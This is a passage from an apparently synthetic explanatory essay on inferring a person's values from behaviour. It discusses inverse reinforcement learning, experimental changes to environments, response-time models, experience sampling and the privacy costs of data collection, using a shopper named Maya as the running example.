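| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.96 |

Ten records from ten situations are much more useful for inferring values than a thousand from one. If scores follow a bell curve, they rank two people correctly 72% of the time at a reliability of 0.40 and 87% of the time at 0.85.

The bottom row looks best and would give a good average, but it would give no if-then signature. With one record per situation, an analyst can't separate a person's particular way of reacting from a passing fluctuation. Measuring a signature takes repeated records, perhaps 150 in all. Ten records from each of ten situations are a reasonable start on both the average and the signature.

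Reliability is lower in real logs than the formula suggests because the people in them meet different situations. If everyone faces the same situations, one that makes people spend more raises all the scores equally and doesn't affect the comparison. But if each person faces a different set, the situations' usual effects add *S/s* to the denominator. If *S* is 0.30, reliability falls from 0.40 to 0.25 for a thousand records from one situation, and from 0.85 to 0.75 for ten records from each of ten situations.

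Even that assumes each person's situations are drawn at random. Maya had a low income every week of the year, so the 52 weeks count as one situation. An analyst could get more variety by combining her grocery orders with her spending on restaurants, presents and train tickets, but all of it would still come from the same low-income year.

### Changing the circumstances

A change in circumstances can help show why someone acts as they do. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square called x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding, but less so, and the person passes through it when it's on the way. An observer can find out by moving the walls. If the person goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least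 11, y must be worth something, and the distances show roughly how much.

Amin and Singh proved that the number of such experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes under ideal conditions, where the experimenter can rearrange the world at will and see what the person would do everywhere in it. For 100 outcomes, about 20 experiments would be enough to estimate each outcome's value to within 1% of the difference between the worst and best values. By contrast, when they simulated mazes in which the best square was worth 10, the best analysis of a single maze was still off by more than 5 on at least one square.

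Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the exact condition under which two environments are enough. With only one environment, potential shaping leaves the analyst free to choose a number for every state. If a second environment differs enough from the first, the analyst can only add the same constant to every reward, because one reward function has to explain the choices in both.

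For example, Omar may value being subscribed to his film service at 1 a month, or he may value the act of joining at 10 and the rest at nothing. Suppose joining costs him 5 and γ is 0.9. If subscriptions run until he cancels, joining is worth 10 − 5 = 5 on either explanation, so he joins. If they lapse after a month, joining is worth 1 − 5 = −4 if he values being subscribed, so he doesn't join. If he values the act of joining, it is still worth 10 − 5 = 5, so he does. An analyst who sees him under both kinds of contract can tell which explanation is right.

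Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments a person is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the situation changes regardless of what the person does, as the weather does. Maya's shopping can't show how much she enjoys sunny weeks in themselves, because nothing she buys affects the sun. Accurate predictions may still be possible. In a simulated maze with wind, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the true rewards, but they could work out the best behaviour under new wind patterns after observing behaviour under four others.

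Their results also show that an analyst who lists the possible motives in advance can work with less varied data, because there are fewer numbers to estimate. But if the list includes thrift and comfort and omits poverty, the analysis will attribute the effects of poverty to thrift and comfort.

### Which changes are worth making?

Some changes to a person's environment reveal much more about their values than others. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a maze with three goals in which a person walks to the nearest. Watching the same maze repeatedly would never reveal the other two goals, so their method picks a next maze where the current estimate of the person's goals would probably do worst.

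Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead pick the environment that should add the most information. With 100 random mazes to choose from, their method needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as one that took the mazes in turn and used 100. Some of the most useful mazes had no route to any goal. The simulated person wandered at random in them, which showed that all the reachable squares were equally unrewarding.

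In the same experiments, Villin and colleagues used 1,000 unfamiliar environments to test what they had learned. A reward inferred from one environment led to worse results than copying the behaviour seen there, even though the usual reason for inferring a reward is that it should carry over to new conditions better than a copy would.

They also prove that the error in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that play no role in any of the observed environments, and more data from those environments does not reduce it. The order of environments can also matter a great deal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two simple layouts and finds that lessons from one carry over to the other, but not the reverse.

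All these demonstrations used simulated people with one fixed reward. Some evidence from real people suggests that a new option can reveal preferences that a log doesn't show. In an experiment published in 2022, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let some of about 2,000 smartphone users set limits on their own future screen time. Those users cut their use substantially. The economists estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of social media use. The exact figure depends on their model, but an analyst who saw only the hours of use would have had no reason to suspect that people wanted to cut any of them.

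### What would settle Maya's case?

If only one of the four explanations of Maya's shopping is true, observing how she shops after a lasting rise in pay and on a website that lists products in random order would show which one.

Starting with a pay rise is slightly better than starting with the list. The pay rise alone would be enough to identify the cause if it was a low income or a belief about brands. If her groceries stayed the same, the analyst would also need to shuffle the list to tell thrift from the effect of the sorting order. If the four explanations are equally likely, starting with the pay rise takes 1.5 changes on average, compared with 1.75 for starting with the list.

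In practice the shop would start by shuffling the products on the list, because that costs less than raising Maya's pay. It could also use changes that happen anyway, such as payday. Many people have more to spend just after they are paid, so if Maya buys better cheese in those weeks, a shortage of money is probably part of the reason she doesn't buy it in others. A gift voucher would be a poorer substitute for a pay rise, since she might treat it as a windfall and spend it on things she would never buy from her wages. A long experiment could also change the preferences it is meant to measure, because a year of good cheese may give her a taste for it.

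No set of changes would settle everything. Amin and Singh point out that someone who cares about nothing could behave in any way, including exactly as Maya does. Choices also can't determine the scale of a reward, so they don't show whether Maya cares twice as much as Omar about everything. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies too, because it already allows for every possible change.

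### Recording what the person saw and believed

A shop can easily record which products it displayed and in what order. That record would correct the mistake about the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts, at least if they were not on the page. It is harder to establish whether she looked at everything on the page.

Beliefs are harder still. Economists often assume that people's expectations match the real probabilities, but for Maya this would mean assuming that she knows how brands differ, which rules out the fourth explanation without evidence. Rawat and Rust describe research that instead assumed people's preferences and inferred their beliefs. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so their choices of where to serve reveal how they think each direction affects their chances. Few purchases have such an obvious goal, so it would be simpler to ask Maya how much better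 she expects the expensive pasta to taste.

Researchers usually collect the rest of the context by experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people at random moments to report where they are, who is with them and how they feel. The watches that Diener and Larsen handed out were an early version. To compare situations across different places, many researchers use the DIAMONDS ratings, which John Rauthmann and colleagues published in 2014. The letters stand for eight features:

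- Duty: there is a job to do.
- Intellect: the situation calls for thought.
- Adversity: someone faces threats or criticism.
- Mating: a possible romantic partner is present.
- pOsitivity: the situation is pleasant.
- Negativity: it could cause stress or frustration.
- Deception: someone may be lying.
- Sociality: people are talking or could be.

The five studies of adults' reactions by Kuper and colleagues used these eight features, and the method worked well enough to show that people differ in how they react. It carries the familiar risk that a bad mood skews people's answers. The features also leave out money, which matters for value inference. A week when Maya can't afford cheese and a week when she can might get identical ratings, so an analyst would have to add questions about whatever limits the choice being studied.

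### Reasons and second thoughts

Asking Maya why she buys cheap pasta may not reveal the reason, because people often don't know what influenced them. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right most often (40%) and the pair on the far left least often (12%). Nobody gave the position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Maya could likewise sincerely say that she chose the pasta to save money when she chose it because it came first on the page.

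So a stated reason is poor evidence of what caused a choice. It is better evidence of what the person considers a good reason for it, which is closer to an endorsed value than anything in a purchase record. This reading fits the results of the long interviews with American adults, which helped a model predict people's opinions but not how they divided real money.

Another approach is to ask people later whether they are glad of what they did. This might work because temptation affects how much a guest eats from the host's refilled bowl of crisps, but has little effect on what the guest thinks of it the next morning. If what the guest ate conflicts with their later opinion of it, something other than their values probably influenced at least one of them. The comparison can't detect an error that affects both. For example, if Maya wrongly believes that all fish is equally sustainable, she will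 buy the cheap kind and be content with it afterwards.

Later judgements are also biased. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rate the same medical decision as better when they learn it turned out well. Maya's answer to a question about a dinner party might therefore reflect how much her guests enjoyed it. Asking her several times and including evenings that went badly would help.

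### Choosing the next question

We need fewer questions if each one depends on the previous answer. Suppose we want to know how much extra Maya would pay for good cheese when she has guests, and we are sure it's between nothing and £8. We ask whether she would pay £4. If she says yes, we try £6, and if not, £2. Each answer halves the range, so five questions narrow it to 25p. Asking about every 25p step in turn could take 31 questions. Amin and Singh's proof relies on the same method.

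But one careless answer sends all the later questions in the wrong direction. If Maya answers each question wrongly 10% of the time, she gets all five right only 59% of the time. Practical methods therefore keep some probability on every amount, so they can return to a range that an earlier answer seemed to exclude.

Language models can also ask open questions. In 2023, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had a model interview people about topics such as which articles they would like to read and when stealing food is acceptable. The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves, and participants found the process less work. They also said the questions made them think of considerations they had missed. Such questions would help if Maya has forgotten to mention her guests. But if people form some preferences only when asked, as the experiments with bets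 suggest, a good interviewer may help create the value it reports.

### How long did the choice take?

People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they find it hard to choose. Many websites already record the decision times needed to estimate the strength of a preference this way.

The usual model is the drift-diffusion model. A person deciding between A and B gathers noisy impressions of which is better until the balance in favour of one reaches a threshold *a*. If A is better by *d*, then

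P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 a d))

average time = (a/d) · (2 P(A) − 1).

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that the first line is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so an analyst who discards the response times is left with the ordinary model. The table sets *a* to 1, and the unit of time is arbitrary.

| How much better A is | Chance of choosing A | Average time |
|---|---|---|
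| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart from choices alone. Someone would have to watch dozens of purchases to see the difference between 95% and 99.8%, but the average response time falls by nearly half. This fits the finding in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) that response times add most when preferences are strong, as in a year-long record of someone buying cheap pasta.

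Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, tested the idea on data from an earlier experiment in which people chose between rewards at different dates. They fitted a model that used response times to 100 of each person's choices and predicted 40 others with an average error rate of 6%, lower than that of a model without response times. Including response times also made people look more patient. That difference could matter a lot, because a small error about patience can badly distort an inferred reward. The 40 choices came from the same experiment as the 100, so the result doesn't show how well the model would predict choices in a new situation.

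Speed also depends on the person and the task. In the model, a cautious person with a high *a* is slow about everything. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing response times only within groups of similar choices, such as those made by one person, and by using only the rank of each time. In simulations, the method matched a model without response times using 61 to 83% of the data. The simulated people were never interrupted, whereas Maya might stop halfway through an order to answer the door.

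Response times measure how strongly someone prefers an option, but not why they prefer it. Maya would reach for the cheapest packet just as fast whether she was broke or miserly.

### What friends know

A friend may know things that aren't in any log, including whether Maya has any money. Friends can also be accurate about behaviour. In 2008, Simine Vazire and Matthias Mehl checked people's predictions of their own daily behaviour, and predictions by others close to them, against recordings from a device that participants wore for four days. The two sets of predictions were about equally accurate overall, though each was better for some behaviours.

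Values are a harder case. Kibeom Lee, Michael Ashton and colleagues reported in 2009 that people tend to assume those close to them resemble them in honesty and openness, two traits closely connected with values. A generous friend may therefore describe Maya as generous. Friends also see her mostly in their own company. A colleague, a sister and a neighbour would be better to ask than three people from the same choir, because they see her in a wider range of situations.

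### A fair test

Most of the studies described so far test a model on further records of the same kind. A fairer test would hold out all the records from certain situations. An analyst could build Maya's profile from ordinary weeks alone, write down what it implies for weeks with guests and weeks after a pay rise, and only then look at those weeks. Splitting her records at random would not work, because the data used to build the profile would then include every kind of week.

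The best opportunities are changes that people know about in advance. Researchers could recruit people who are about to retire, move house or start a better-paid job, collect their logs beforehand and follow them for a year afterwards. They could use the earlier logs to check whether the profile is stable and the later ones to check whether it applies to new circumstances.

The predictions would need two comparisons. One is with a forecast based on demographic facts such as age, income and household size. If Maya's income predicts her shopping as well as her supposed thrift does, the thrift has added nothing. The other is with how consistently people behave when they meet the same new situation twice, since no profile can be expected to predict them better than they repeat themselves. Together these give a score like the one for the interview-based simulations, except that it starts from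 demographic facts:

progress = (model − demographics) / (retest − demographics).

Suppose demographic facts predict 60% of people's choices, and people repeat 80% of their own choices. A model that predicts 76% of choices in familiar situations closes 80% of the gap between those two figures. If it predicts 66% in held-out situations, it closes only 30% of the gap there. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that a model's agreement with people in one setting doesn't guarantee agreement in another.

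The test should also include changes that ought to make no difference. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 experiments, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A model of Maya that predicts a change in her shopping after every event would do well on a test that included only events that do change it, such as pay rises and dinner parties. Researchers could detect this error by adding a week in which the shop changes only its logo.

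Good predictions would still not show that Maya endorses the value. Asking her may not settle it either, because people can accept a description that isn't specific to them. Bertram Forer reported in 1949 that students rated a description of their personality 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy on average, although he had given them all the same one. So Maya should see her profile alongside other people's, without knowing which is hers and before she reads any explanation. She should answer two separate questions: whether the description is true of her, and whether she would want to live by it.

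### What it would cost

Much of this data takes effort to provide. In 2023, Cornelia Wrzus and Andreas Neubauer reviewed 477 articles on experience sampling. The average study sent six prompts a day for a week, and people answered 79% of them, or about 33 reports each. At that rate, collecting the 150 or so reports needed to measure a signature would take a month and interrupt the person about 190 times. At a minute per prompt, that is about three hours of their time. People willing to do this may also be unrepresentative.

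The loss of privacy is probably the greater drawback. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed in 2015 that the place and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of people in the card records of 1.1 million. A log that also included Maya's income, her beliefs, her regrets and who she was with would be much more revealing, and it would include her guests without their consent. The data that would most improve the inference is often the data she has most reason to keep private. Processing it on her own phone would reduce the risk of a leak, but she might still not want it recorded there.

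The amount of data required depends on how much anyone needs to know about a person's values. A complete account of Maya's values would take months of records from many parts of her life, but an assistant that only has to buy wine for Saturday can ask her how much she wants to spend.
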